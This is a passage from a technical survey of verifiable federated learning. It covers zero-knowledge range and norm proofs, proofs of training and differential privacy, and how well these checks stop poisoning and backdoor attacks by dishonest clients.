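Suppose every entry must lie between −5 and 5, and hospital 3 wants to prove this for an entry equal to 4. It adds 5 to get 9, which is 1001 in four bits. It also subtracts 4 from 5 to get 1, or 0001. For both numbers, it proves that each bit is 0 or 1 and that the bits, weighted by 8, 4, 2 and 1, add up to the number. Four bits can only represent 0 to 15, so the first proof shows that the entry is at least −5 and the second that it is at most 5. An entry of −6 would fail because −6 + 5 is −1, which is 1008 modulo the small prime 1009 used earlier and doesn't fit in four bits.

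Bulletproofs can merge the range proofs for all entries into one. For 262,144 entries of 8 bits each, the merged proof has 46 group elements, or about 1.5 kB.

For a norm bound of 5, the squares of the update's entries must add up to at most 25. The client commits to the square of each entry, proves that each square is correct, and adds the commitments together. One more range proof then shows that the total is at most 25. For the update (1, 2), the total is 1 + 4 = 5, which is within the limit.

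Arithmetic in the field lets some oversized updates pass the check. For example, the update (28, 15) has a norm of about 32, but its squares, 784 and 225, add up to 1009, which is 0 modulo 1009, so it would pass any bound. To rule out such *wrap-around*, the client also has to prove that each entry lies between −5 and 5. The two squares then add up to at most 50, which is below 1009. This range check doesn't exclude any valid update, since an update with a norm of at most 5 can't contain an entry outside that range. Real fields are much bigger, but without the range check a dishonest client could still cause wrap-around by using bigger entries.

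### How ACORN attaches proofs to masked updates

In secure aggregation, a range proof is useless if the client proves it for one update and then sends a masked version of another. Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, solved this by having each client commit to its update and to its mask, with a single 32-byte commitment for each. The client sends these with its masked update and three proofs:

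1. The masked update is the sum of the committed update and the committed mask.
2. Every entry of the committed update lies in the agreed range.
3. The committed update obeys the application's own rule, such as a norm bound. For statistics, the rule might be that at most k entries are 1 and the rest are 0.

ACORN needs the second proof even when the application has no rule, because it packs several entries into one large number to save bandwidth. For example, packing 1 and 2 in base 100 gives 1 + 2·100 = 201. A client that used 301 in place of 1 would get 501, which the server would unpack as 1 and 5.

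These proofs don't show that a client used the correct mask. In the masking example from the first section, the total masks of the three hospitals were 15, 78 and 7, which add up to 0 modulo 100. Hospital 3 could commit to its honest value, 2, and to a mask of 4 instead of 7. It would then send 6, and all three of its proofs would be valid, but the server would compute a sum of 3 instead of 6.

Bell and colleagues check only that the clients' masks have the right total. A proof that a client derived its mask correctly would have to cover the key exchange and the random number generator behind the mask. The server adds up the clients' commitments to their masks and subtracts the total that it recovers during unmasking. If the masks are right, only a multiple of H remains, as in the Schnorr proof for a plain sum. Each client knows one part of that multiple and answers the server's challenge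 for its own part, and the server adds up the answers. No client sees all the others' messages, so the clients can't compute the challenge by hashing, and the server chooses it. The server has to commit to the challenge in advance so that it can't adapt it to what the clients send.

If the check fails, the server cannot identify which client cheated, so it abandons the round. One hostile client can therefore block every round. A second version, ACORN-robust, finds the cheaters and removes their updates, but it assumes that the server follows the protocol, and the number of communication rounds grows with the logarithm of n. *Armadillo*, a successor from 2025, gives similar guarantees in a constant number of rounds.

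### Squares instead of bits

For larger ranges, ACORN does not split numbers into bits. A number x lies between 0 and 9 exactly when x·(9 − x) is not negative. The client proves this by writing 4·x·(9 − x) + 1 as a sum of three squares, which is always possible when x·(9 − x) is not negative. For x = 3, the expression equals 73 = 8² + 3² + 0². For x = 11, it equals −87, which is not a sum of squares. This method takes three extra numbers per entry for any range, compared with 16 bits per entry for a 16-bit range.

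Modulo a prime, −87 could still be a sum of squares, so wrap-around is again a danger. A crude check is enough here because the entries have 16 bits, while wrap-around requires numbers of about 124 bits. Bell and colleagues use an efficient proof based on random combinations of the entries. With a million entries, the bound it proves is too loose by a factor of about five million, but still far below the size needed for wrap-around.

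The norm bound works in a similar way. Every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares, so the client writes the difference between the squared bound and the update's squared norm in that form. With a bound of 5, the update (1, 2) has a squared norm of 5, which leaves 25 − 5 = 20 = 4² + 2² + 0² + 0². This adds only four numbers for the whole update.

### Flat proofs, growing proving time

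Bell and colleagues trained four networks on a laptop, with and without range limits. Subtracting one set of results from the other gives the cost of the limits for one client in one round:

| Network | Parameters | Extra computation | Extra upload | Total computation, compared with secure aggregation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for digits (MNIST) | 19,000 | 5.4 s | 1.6 kB | 5.5 times |
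| LeNet-5, for photographs | 62,000 | 17.4 s | 1.7 kB | 21 times |
| ResNet-20, for photographs | 273,000 | 75.6 s | 1.9 kB | 4.6 times |
| LSTM, for text | 818,000 | 226 s | 2 kB | 1.8 times |

Rizzini and colleagues list almost the same figures in their survey, including 75.6 seconds and 2.0 kB for ResNet-20. Their 3.9 seconds for the digit network seems wrong, because a round took 6.59 seconds with the limits and 1.19 seconds without them.

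From the smallest network to the largest, the parameter count grows 43-fold and the extra computation 42-fold, but the extra upload grows by only about a quarter. Switching to a 192-byte Groth16 proof would save less than 2 kB per client, which is negligible next to the update. The obstacle is proving time. A Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower than the laptop, so the proof for ResNet-20 would take it nearly four minutes per round. The last column depends mostly on how long the clients train. LeNet-5 trains in under a second per round, so the proof takes most of the time, whereas the text model trains for almost five minutes.

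### A direct comparison with Groth16

RoFL, the earlier system by Lycklama and colleagues, commits to every parameter separately and proves the ranges with bits. They also tested Groth16 on the same task, an 8-bit limit on each of 8,192 entries:

| | Groth16 | Bulletproofs range proof |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 610 s | 5.5 s |
| Proof size | 192 bytes | 1,050 kB |
| Verification time | 0.01 s | 0.57 s |
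| Trusted setup | 619 s | None |

Avent and colleagues had left open whether specialized protocols are more efficient. In this test, the specialized range proof took the client less than a hundredth of the time that the Groth16 proof did. Bulletproofs operate directly on the commitments, while the Groth16 circuit has to recompute them. The range proof is only about 1 kB of the 1,050 kB. The rest proves that each of the 8,192 commitments is well formed, an overhead that ACORN avoids by using a single commitment. With 262,000 parameters, a RoFL client uploads 51 MB, 48 times the size of the plain update.

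### Checking a random sample

Lycklama and colleagues reduce the work by checking only a random sample of the update's entries. The server picks the sample after the client has committed to the update, so the client can't change those entries. If 0.5% of the entries break the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them with probability 1 in 100 million. Sampling cut the proving time for 262,000 parameters from 154 seconds to 9.

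Sampling is less likely to catch an attack that changes fewer entries. Bell and colleagues reject this kind of sampling because a client can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount. Lycklama and colleagues tested an attacker who enlarged only the biggest entries of its update, and on the photograph task the attack failed completely when it enlarged 2% of the entries or fewer. This result is encouraging but covers only one strategy. Sampling also can't protect a norm bound, since a single unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

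Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, found a way to sample that does work for norms. Their system, RiseFL, multiplies the hidden update by random public vectors:

1. The client commits to each entry of its update u.
2. The server announces a random seed. Everyone hashes it together with the clients' public keys to generate k random vectors. Typically k has to be several thousand, and the experiments used 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000. The hashing prevents the server from choosing a vector such as (1, 0, …, 0), which would single out one entry.
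3. For each random vector a, the client computes the inner product of a and u. Since the commitments are additive, the server can check a commitment to this number without learning it.
4. The client proves that the squares of the k inner products add up to less than a threshold.

On average, each squared inner product equals the squared norm of u, so the mean of 1,000 or more is a good estimate of it, though a single one is not. The client therefore needs about k range proofs instead of one for each parameter.

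The check can pass updates that slightly exceed the bound. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that an honest client fails with probability at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. With 1,000 vectors, an update 1.2 times the bound will probably pass, and one 1.4 times the bound will almost certainly fail. The maximum expected damage from a cheater is 1.24 times what an exact check would allow, or 1.08 times with 9,000 vectors. This difference hardly matters because the bound is itself a rough guess.

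They timed all three systems with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, using 1,000 vectors for RiseFL:

| System | Client's computation | Server's computation | Communication per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

RiseFL's 28-fold client-side speedup over ACORN is probably overstated. Bell and colleagues reported that ACORN's client took 36 seconds for a longer update of 131,072 entries, though on a newer laptop. RiseFL is still faster, but it needs about 12 times as much communication as ACORN because it commits to each parameter separately.

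VPFL, another system in Rizzini and colleagues' survey, also uses Bulletproofs to bound each parameter. It adds proofs that the client committed to a dataset and that the server added the updates correctly. Outsiders can check all of these proofs. For a small digit network, the bound takes 92 milliseconds to prove and 41 to verify. VPFL does not prove that the client produced the update by training on the committed dataset.

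### Several servers checking shares of an update

Clients can avoid elliptic-curve arithmetic if at least two servers take part and do not collude. Each client splits its update into random shares that add up to it and gives each server one share. A server can add and scale shares on its own, but checking a bit or a square requires multiplying two hidden values, which it can't do alone, so the client helps with that step.

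For example, a client wants to show two servers that its secret x = 1 is a bit, so that x·(x − 1) = 0, with all arithmetic modulo 97. It splits x into 30 and 68. It then picks two random numbers, 5 and 3, and draws two lines:

- f(X) = 5 − 4X starts at 5 and passes through x at X = 1.
- g(X) = 3 − 3X starts at 3 and passes through x − 1 at X = 1.

The client multiplies f and g to get h(X) = 12X² − 27X + 15 and sends each server shares of 5, 3 and the coefficients of h. The servers combine their shares of h(1) and confirm that it is 0. Then they pick a random point other than 0 and 1, say 2, and combine their shares of f(2), g(2) and h(2). They get −3, −3 and 9, and since (−3)·(−3) = 9, they accept. The random starting values, 5 and 3, hide x. If x were 2, the client would have to use a false h, which could agree with f·g at no more than two points.

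Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced a check of this kind in their 2017 system Prio. In 2019, Boneh, Boyle and colleagues described a general class of such methods, called *fully linear proofs*, in which the verifier needs only weighted sums of the secret data and the proof, which servers can compute from shares. For simple repetitive rules, such as a bound on a sum of squares, the proof can be much shorter than the update.

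Finding the servers is difficult. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside non-profit running one server. Su, Bangalore and colleagues add in *SCIF* that if a server is malicious, Prio and several successors mainly guarantee privacy and no longer guarantee that the inputs are valid.

EIFFeL (2022) needs no extra servers because the clients check each other's shares. Every client has to send shares of its whole update to all the others. In Zhu and colleagues' test with 100,000 parameters, each client needed 12.5 GB of communication and 26 minutes of computation.

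### What norm bounds stop

Lycklama and colleagues tested norm bounds on the digit and photograph tasks described in the first section. Bounds of 4 for digits and 5 for photographs stopped the single-round backdoor, even when the attacker knew the bound and adapted to it.

A fixed bound is hard to choose. Bounds of 0.1 and 1 slowed training because honest clients had to shrink their updates. Honest updates also get smaller as the model improves, so a bound that fits at the start becomes too loose. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recommend setting the bound in each round to 1.5 times the median norm that the clients report.

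They then let attackers take part in every round under this rule:

| Attack | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, common images | Succeeds on under 10% of targeted images | Under 10% |
| Several attackers, common images | Over 50% when attackers are 27% of the round | Over 50% when they are 50% |
| One attacker, rare images | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |

The rare images were sevens written with a bar across the middle, which the attacker wanted the model to read as ones, and one airline's aircraft, which it wanted classified as trucks. Honest clients have few such images, so their updates don't correct the error. An attacker can also make common images rare by adding a small pattern to them. None of this requires forging an update. In many of the tests, training normally on mislabelled images worked nearly as well as forging one, and an attacker who did so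 would pass even a full proof of training.

Lycklama and colleagues conclude that norm bounds are still valuable because, with hundreds of thousands of phones, an attacker is unlikely to be selected round after round. That argument doesn't apply to a small group of hospitals, which may all take part in every round. With only three clients, an attacker has a third of the influence without enlarging its update. In the three-hospital example, the honest updates have norms of about 2.2, 3 and 2.2, so the bound is about 3.35. Hospital 3's dishonest update, (−1, 4), has a norm of 4.1 and fails. If the hospital sends (−0.8, 3.2) instead, the update passes and the average becomes (1.07, 1.73), close to the (1, 2) the hospital wanted.

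### Rules about more than size

A norm bound also doesn't show that the client did any work, since the update (0, 0) passes every bound. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) therefore lets a federation choose other rules, called policies. In one, a hospital commits to its data and proves that its local model's error on this data is below a threshold. In another, it proves that learning a new task has not made the model much worse at earlier ones. A third is for models that each hospital adapts to its own patients, and requires the contribution to follow from the agreed objective. Anyone who keeps the public messages can recheck the proofs later, for example in an audit.

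These policies connect the update to data, which range and norm proofs cannot do. Checking the error requires running the model on the data, but not proving every training step. George and colleagues say that the proof doesn't show that the data is genuine. A hospital that wants the model to misread certain scans could commit to mislabelled scans, on which a poisoned model has a low error. An error threshold also can't rule out fake training, because late in the process the global model may already meet the threshold, and a hospital could send it back unchanged.

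## Clients proving that an update came from training

An update can satisfy every limit on its size without any training behind it. To rule this out, a client has to prove how it produced the update. For one client in one round, the full claim has five parts:

1. The client started from the current global model θ.
2. It ran the declared training program, which fixes the network, the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.
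3. It used the data D that it had committed to earlier.
4. It made all random choices from a seed s that it could not pick freely.
5. The update u is the final model minus θ.

The client proves that u = Train(θ, D, s) − θ. The public statement contains the program, the round number, a hash of θ, and commitments to D, s and u. The witness contains D, s, u and every intermediate value of the computation. Secure aggregation must use the same commitment to u, as in ACORN.

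Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) prove almost the same claim about released language models in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Their system, VFT, shows that a model was trained from a public starting point using a declared program, and its commitments cover the data's sources, preprocessing and licences. In federated learning, the starting point changes every round, and with secure aggregation the client has to hide its update as well as its data.

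### What one training step adds to the witness

The training step in the second section had only one weight. Adding a layer shows how the forward and backward passes depend on each other. The network now predicts w·ReLU(v·x), with weights v = 1 and w = 0.5. The training example is still x = 2 and y = 3, and the learning rate is still 0.1.

| Phase | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | v·x = 2, ReLU gives 2, prediction 0.5·2 = 1, error 1 − 3 = −2 |
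| Backward pass, slope for w | −2·2 = −4 |
| Backward pass, slope for v | −2·0.5 = −1, times 1 for the ReLU, times x = −2 |
| Parameter update | w becomes 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, v becomes 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

The backward pass reuses the output of the ReLU, its sign bit and the old weight w, so the circuit has to force both passes to use the same values. Otherwise, a client could run the forward pass on one example and take the slopes from another.

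For a realistic layer, suppose there are 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and a batch of 16 examples. The layer has a million weights.

| Phase | Multiplications | Numbers added to the witness |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 16 million | 16,000 outputs before ReLU and 16,000 after |
| Backward pass | 32 million | 1 million slopes for the weights and 32,000 for the layer's values |
| Parameter update | 1 million | 1 million new weights |

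Sumcheck can prove the matrix products without putting each multiplication into the witness. The numbers in the last column must still go in, and most need a quotient, a remainder and range checks for rounding. Running this layer without training adds 32,000 numbers, while a training step adds about 65 times as many. The ratio is smaller in networks that apply the same weights many times to each example, such as image and language models. An optimiser such as Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, adds millions more.

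Training also consists of many steps, and the new weights from each step must be the old weights of the next.

### Two systems built for federated learning

Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain*, tested their method on Iris, a small standard dataset of flower measurements, with 75 training examples and 1,200 passes over them. They estimated that the setup for a single circuit covering the whole training run would need at least 30 terabytes of memory and nearly 1,000 days, so they split the training into identical pieces, one for each example in each pass, and made a Groth16 proof for every piece. All the pieces share one circuit and one setup.

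The pieces have to fit together. If the model before and after each piece were a public value, anyone could check that they match, but the aggregator would see every intermediate model and might reconstruct training data from them. Xing and colleagues hide the models with masks. In Groth16, the verifier combines the public values a₁, a₂ and so on with fixed elements K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on from the verification key:

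P = K₀ + a₁·K₁ + a₂·K₂ + …

Suppose a₁ is 9. The client picks a random mask, say 40, and publishes 49 instead. It also replaces K₀ with K₀ − 40·K₁. The sum P stays the same, because −40 + 49 = 9, so the ordinary check still works. The client then adds two Sigma protocols. One shows that it changed K₀ only by known multiples of the other elements. The other shows that the masks on one piece's output equal the masks on the next piece's input, so if the masked values also match, the hidden models match.

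The Iris run has 75 × 1,200 = 90,000 pieces. Xing and colleagues report that each proof took 90 seconds to make and 26 seconds to check on a machine with 4 gigabytes of memory. One after another, the proofs would take 94 days to make and 27 days to check. Their abstract gives a running time of roughly less than a minute in parallel, but that would take 90,000 machines for Iris, and each proof would still take 90 seconds. A second task, predicting house prices from 90 examples, needed 500 proofs of 50 seconds each, or about seven hours in total. Making the pieces larger saves little time, since ten passes took 439 seconds to prove as one piece and about 507 seconds as ten separate pieces.

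The proof also does not establish the full claim, because clients do not commit to the data they use in the witness. A dishonest client could therefore make up a new example for every piece. Xing and colleagues aim only to show that a client used "some local data", and they assume that clients are lazy rather than malicious. The proof does work against a lazy client, but producing it takes far more computation than the training the client wanted to avoid. Xing and colleagues describe an earlier system by Rückel and colleagues in which clients do commit to their data, but it supports only linear regression.

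In *Federify* (Keshavarzkalhori, Pérez-Solà and colleagues, 2023), clients train a Gaussian naive Bayes classifier instead of using gradient descent. The classifier stores the mean and standard deviation of each feature in each class, so with four features and three classes, as in Iris, it has 24 parameters. Training is easy to check because it has no backward pass or sequence of steps. For example, to check the mean of 1, 3 and 2, a circuit only needs to verify that 3·mean = 1 + 3 + 2. Clients encrypt their parameters, attach a zk-SNARK, and send both to a smart contract that adds up the encrypted values. A group of semi-trusted participants holds shares of the decryption key, so no single participant can read a client's parameters.

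Keshavarzkalhori and colleagues say that the proofs prevent model poisoning, but the proofs can block only parameters that break the circuit's rules. A client can still compute correct means from invented measurements. The approach also doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their weights have no formula like the one for means.

### Proofs of training from outside federated learning

Researchers have proved larger training runs for a different purpose, where a company trains a model on private data and wants to convince a customer or regulator that it did so correctly. The mathematics is the same as for a federated client, but there is only one prover, and it has strong hardware and plenty of time.

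According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Garg and colleagues built the first practical protocols of this kind in 2023, for logistic regression. For a model with about 1,000 parameters, the paper lists 3,690 seconds for committing, 600 for proving and 30 for checking. The proof is 350 MB, tens of thousands of times the size of the model.

zkDL, the system whose treatment of ReLU and rounding came up in the second section, handles neural networks. A prover that has finished training already knows every intermediate value, so it doesn't have to prove the layers in order. zkDL arranges them side by side in one flat circuit and proves them together. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, credit it with proofs in under a minute for one pass over the data, with networks of tens of millions of parameters. They do not say how much data this covers.

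Kaizen keeps the proof short however long the training lasts. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, prove each step with a GKR-style protocol and chain the proofs by recursion. The number of steps does not have to be fixed in advance. They tested VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, on batches of 16. Their preprint reported 22 minutes per step, which was 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs. Liang and colleagues cite better proving times from the version published later in 2024, along with figures for ZKAudit, a 2024 system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues:

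| | Kaizen | ZKAudit |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-11 | MobileNet v2 |
| Parameters | 10.1 million | 3.5 million |
| Proving one step | 882 s | 328 s |
| Committing | 218 s | Included above |
| Checking | 130 ms | 6 ms |
| Proof size | 1.63 MB | 9 kB |

With 1,000 clients, the aggregator could easily handle Kaizen's proofs, receiving 1.63 GB and spending about two minutes checking them. Proving would be too slow for the clients, though. Five passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 16 take about 313 steps, which a client would need 77 hours to prove in every round. A client that runs only ten steps per round would still need two and a half hours.

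Later systems handle much larger models by training only a small number of weights. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains two narrow matrices alongside a large one. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, while two matrices of width 8 together have 65,536. The client's update contains only these small matrices. The client still has to prove the forward pass through the whole model and pass slopes back through the frozen layers. But it can skip the slopes for the frozen weights and reuse one commitment to those weights in every step.

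*VeriLoRA* (Liao et al., 2026) presented the first proof system for LoRA. Proving one training step on a single example took two to four minutes on one A100 graphics card, as mentioned in the second section. Committing to the intermediate values took longer, adding another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking took less than four seconds. The commitments alone were 136 to 233 MB per step, so a client with 100 steps would upload more than 13 GB.

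In November 2026, Xia and colleagues, who share an author with VeriLoRA, published new measurements of its public code:

| Model | Length of the example | Proving | Checking | Slowdown against the plain step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 tokens | 38 s | 12 s | 5,000 times |
| 7 billion | 512 tokens | 76 s | 18 s | 9,000 times |
| 7 billion | 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 40 s | 11,100 times |
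| 13 billion | 64 tokens | 45 s | 13 s | Not measured |
| 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 47 s | Not measured |

The slowdown is five to eleven times worse than the factor of about 1,000 in the original work, and checking takes far longer than four seconds. If three hospitals each fine-tuned a model for a hundred short steps, proving would take about an hour per round, which is tolerable. Each hospital would need a data-centre graphics card, and the aggregator would spend about another hour checking the proofs. None of these systems is close to practical for phones.

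### Why proving takes so much longer than training

Part of the gap comes from the hardware. Graphics cards train models quickly because they have units that multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers in bulk. Proofs based on elliptic curves use 256-bit numbers, and multiplying two of them takes 64 multiplications of 32-bit pieces, plus the reduction modulo p. Xia and colleagues point out that until very recently provers did not use the fast units and ran on the card's ordinary integer circuits instead.

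The prover also has to commit to its witness, and each number in the witness adds to the time this takes. Xia and colleagues cite a test in which a server processor took 463 seconds to commit to one polynomial with 268 million coefficients and prove its value. In ordinary training, the processor overwrites most intermediate values as soon as the step is over, but a prover has to commit to them all and load them again later to answer the verifier's challenges.

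No single operation accounts for most of the proving time. In VeriLoRA's proofs for the 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took 47% of the time with 64 tokens and 26% with 2,048, while lookups took between 27% and 39%. The work for the frozen weights stayed at about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, but opening the intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds. A chip that speeds up one operation therefore makes another the bottleneck. Full training would lose the benefit of frozen weights, because the client would have to commit to all the weights again after every step.

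Memory is also a limit, since the 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens needed up to 56 GB and could not run on a 40 GB card.

### Proving a random sample of the steps

Clients could save most of this work by committing to the model after every step and proving only a few steps that the aggregator picks afterwards. VeriML, a system from 2021, does this for linear models and shallow networks. The commitments add little work because each one can be an ordinary hash of the model.

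How well this works depends on how the client cheats. Suppose the client has 313 steps and the aggregator asks it to prove ten. A client that did no training and made up all 313 models cannot prove any of the ten, so the aggregator always catches it. An attacker can instead train honestly for 312 steps and put the whole malicious change into one. The aggregator picks the false step with probability 10/313, or about 3%. If the attacker does this in 100 rounds, it gets caught at least once with probability 96%, but a backdoor may need only one round. Limiting how far a single step may move the model would help, because the attacker would have to spread a large change over many steps. Norm proofs like those in the previous section could enforce the limit.

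Committing during training adds its own overhead. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate values and later re-runs sampled parts in trusted hardware instead of proving them. The system slows training by 11% to 36% and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, stores 179 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples.

### Who chooses the random numbers

Training programs use random numbers to pick the examples in each batch, set starting weights, and switch off some units (dropout). A client that controls these numbers can steer the result without breaking any constraint. Suppose a client has committed to two genuine examples, (x = 2, y = 3) and (x = 2, y = −1), and the program takes one gradient step on a random example. With the one-weight model from the second section, the first example moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second moves it to 0.1, so the client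 can choose the result it prefers and still produce a valid proof.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, measured how much the choice of seed can change a model's predictions after long training runs. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets for 1,000 passes each, with 1,000 different seeds. They considered only test examples for which a reference model made a confident prediction, with a probability below 0.45 or above 0.55. For between 1.5% and 13.5% of these examples, depending on the dataset, at least one seed led to the opposite prediction. A single seed may flip fewer examples, but a dishonest trainer who wants to change the prediction for one particular patient or loan applicant can search for a seed that does so.

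A federated client takes far fewer steps, so each batch influences its update more. But the client shares the update with other clients, and the next rounds partly correct it.

Tan and colleagues consider two alternatives to letting the prover choose the seed. One is for the verifier to supply it after the prover has committed to its data. This is awkward for a company with many customers, which would have to train a new model for each of them. It suits federated learning better, since the aggregator already sends every client a program and a model at the start of the round. However, an aggregator that wants to harm one client's contribution could search for a bad seed.

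The other option is to take the seed from a public source of randomness or from a hash. Hashing only the commitment to the data is not enough, because a Pedersen commitment contains a random number that the client could redraw until the hash gives a seed it likes. Hashing the data itself would prevent this, but the client would have to prove the hash inside the circuit. A partial remedy in federated learning is for clients to commit to their data before the first round. Each round's seed can then be a hash of that commitment, the round number and the current global model, so a client would have to predict future global models to choose a commitment that gives it the seeds it wants.

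### Proving that training protected privacy

Random noise needs more care than random batches, because the noise must stay secret from the verifier. Training with *differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. The usual method is DP-SGD, a form of stochastic gradient descent. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out one step for a batch of B examples. First, the client computes the slopes g for each example separately and shrinks them if their norm is above a limit C:

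ḡ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients, adds a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ·C to each coordinate, and divides by B. As in ordinary training, it subtracts a multiple of the result from the model's parameters.

For example, let C = 1 and take two examples with slopes (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has norm 5, so the client scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). The second has norm 0.5, so it stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the client adds noise of (−0.5, 0.3), it gets (0.4, 1.5), then divides by 2 and uses (0.2, 0.75).

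A client may want to skip the privacy noise because it makes the model less accurate, and nobody can tell from one update whether it contains any. If the client picks the noise, it can cancel it out or hide a chosen change in it. If the aggregator picks the seed, it can compute the noise and subtract it, which destroys the privacy. To prevent both, the client commits to a random number a, the aggregator replies with a random number b, and the client uses a + b as its seed. The aggregator can't compute the seed because it doesn't know a, and the client can't choose the seed because it had to fix a before it saw b. The client then proves inside the circuit that it derived the noise from the seed.

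Clipping makes the witness much larger. Ordinary training needs only the gradient for the whole batch, which one matrix product gives. DP-SGD needs the norm of each example's gradient, so for a batch of B examples and a model with d parameters, a simple circuit contains B gradients of d numbers each instead of a single gradient. With 10 million parameters and a batch of 16, that is 160 million numbers per step.

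Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, gave the first full treatment of such proofs in this line of work. They wanted to replace audits in which somebody attacks a finished model to estimate how much it leaks. Such attacks give only a lower bound on the leak, and a good estimate requires the trainer to share intermediate updates. A proof made during training avoids both problems. Tan and colleagues list the system among those in which the verifier helps choose the randomness. Liang and colleagues cite a running time of 100 hours for logistic regression with 41,000 parameters. The auditor has to stay online throughout and gets no proof it could pass on to others. *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) attributes the interactive design to the enormous size of the circuit. It describes the method as unsuitable where every person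 adds noise to their own data, because it requires heavy communication. The amount of communication is also an obstacle for phones in a federated round.

Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VERIDP*, address malicious participants explicitly, and mention federated settings as a case where the usual assumption of honest behaviour fails. Their proofs are short. Xia and colleagues ran the system on an ordinary processor and got these results for one step:

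| Model | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 17 parameters | 0.11 s | 0.15 ms | 3.5 kB |
| Logistic, 513 parameters | 0.16 s | 0.2 ms | 3.7 kB |
| Small neural network, 102,000 parameters | 10.6 s | 0.15 ms | 3.9 kB |

VeriDP's published figures cover models with up to 11.2 million parameters. Proving takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, and memory is the main limit. At 8.5 seconds per example, a batch of 16 takes a little over two minutes. These figures make VeriDP the most realistic of these systems for clients with small models and few training steps. Aggregators could check thousands of its proofs per second.

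### Proving closeness to the best model

Because the training path takes so long to prove, several groups instead prove something about its end point. Tan and colleagues give a second reason for doing so, which is that a trainer can manipulate the path through the seed, but the model that best fits a given dataset does not depend on it.

Their method works for *convex* losses, which have no local minima other than the global one. Logistic regression has such a loss and ordinary neural networks do not. They also add a common penalty, (λ/2)·‖w‖², which makes the loss curve upwards at least as fast as a parabola of known width. If w* is the best model and ∇L(w) is the vector of slopes at w, then

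‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ

All slopes of the loss are zero at the best model. The further w is from that model, the steeper the loss must be at w, so small slopes at w prove that it is close to the best model.

In the one-weight example, take λ = 1. The slope is (2w − 3)·2 + w = 5w − 6, which is zero at w* = 1.2. After the first training step, w is 0.9 and the slope is −1.5. The formula, which the prover can use without knowing w*, guarantees only that w is within 1.5 of w*, although the true distance is 0.3. At w = 1.19 the slope is −0.05, so the guaranteed distance is at most 0.05 and the true distance is 0.01.

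The circuit computes the slopes once over the whole committed dataset, however long the training took. It also tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value, so rounding can make the proved distance too large but never too small. Tan and colleagues proved distances below 0.01 for datasets of 30,000 to a million examples in 13 minutes to five hours. They tried the seed attack on this guarantee by sampling 1,000 models within 0.01 of the best one, and none of the sampled models changed a confident prediction. Tan and colleagues estimate from Garg and colleagues' published figures that proving 1,000 passes over a dataset of similar size would take 145 hours, about 30 times as long as their own proof.

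The guarantee still ties the model to the committed data, but it no longer covers the starting point or the training program, so a client could ignore the global model. The method fails for clients that run only a few local steps, because an honest client stops long before it reaches the best model for its own data. In the example, the honest result 0.9 would need a tolerance of 1.5, which would also admit the starting weight, 0.5, if the tolerance applied to the true distance. Such clients would also save little work. Compared with proving 1,000 passes, the method makes circuits over bits up to 246 times smaller but arithmetic circuits only about four times smaller. If the circuit for proving the training directly grows in proportion to the number of passes, it is smaller than the method's circuit below about four passes for circuits over bits and below about 200 passes for arithmetic circuits.

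*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) divides private training into phases that resemble federated rounds. In each phase, the trainer starts from the previous weights, optimises by any method, proves that the gradient is below a fixed bound, and adds noise to the weights. The loss in each phase depends on the weights from the previous one, so the proof also covers the starting weights. A federation could treat each round as such a phase if its loss is convex and its clients train until the gradient is small.

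### Proving performance on test data

For neural networks, a client can commit to its local model, run it on a public test set, and prove that the accuracy is above some threshold. This needs only forward passes. Liao and colleagues cite zkCNN, which proves a run of the image network VGG-16 in 88 seconds, with a 341 kB proof that takes 59 milliseconds to check. Such a proof is useful only if secure aggregation hides the update, because an aggregator that can see the update can run the test itself.

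Testing the model's accuracy on a public test set does not tie the update to the client's data at all. A client could return the global model unchanged, as with PoCoFL's error threshold, or train on the test set itself. A good score also does not rule out a backdoor. The test works after any number of local steps, but a few steps may change the accuracy too little to distinguish training from no training.

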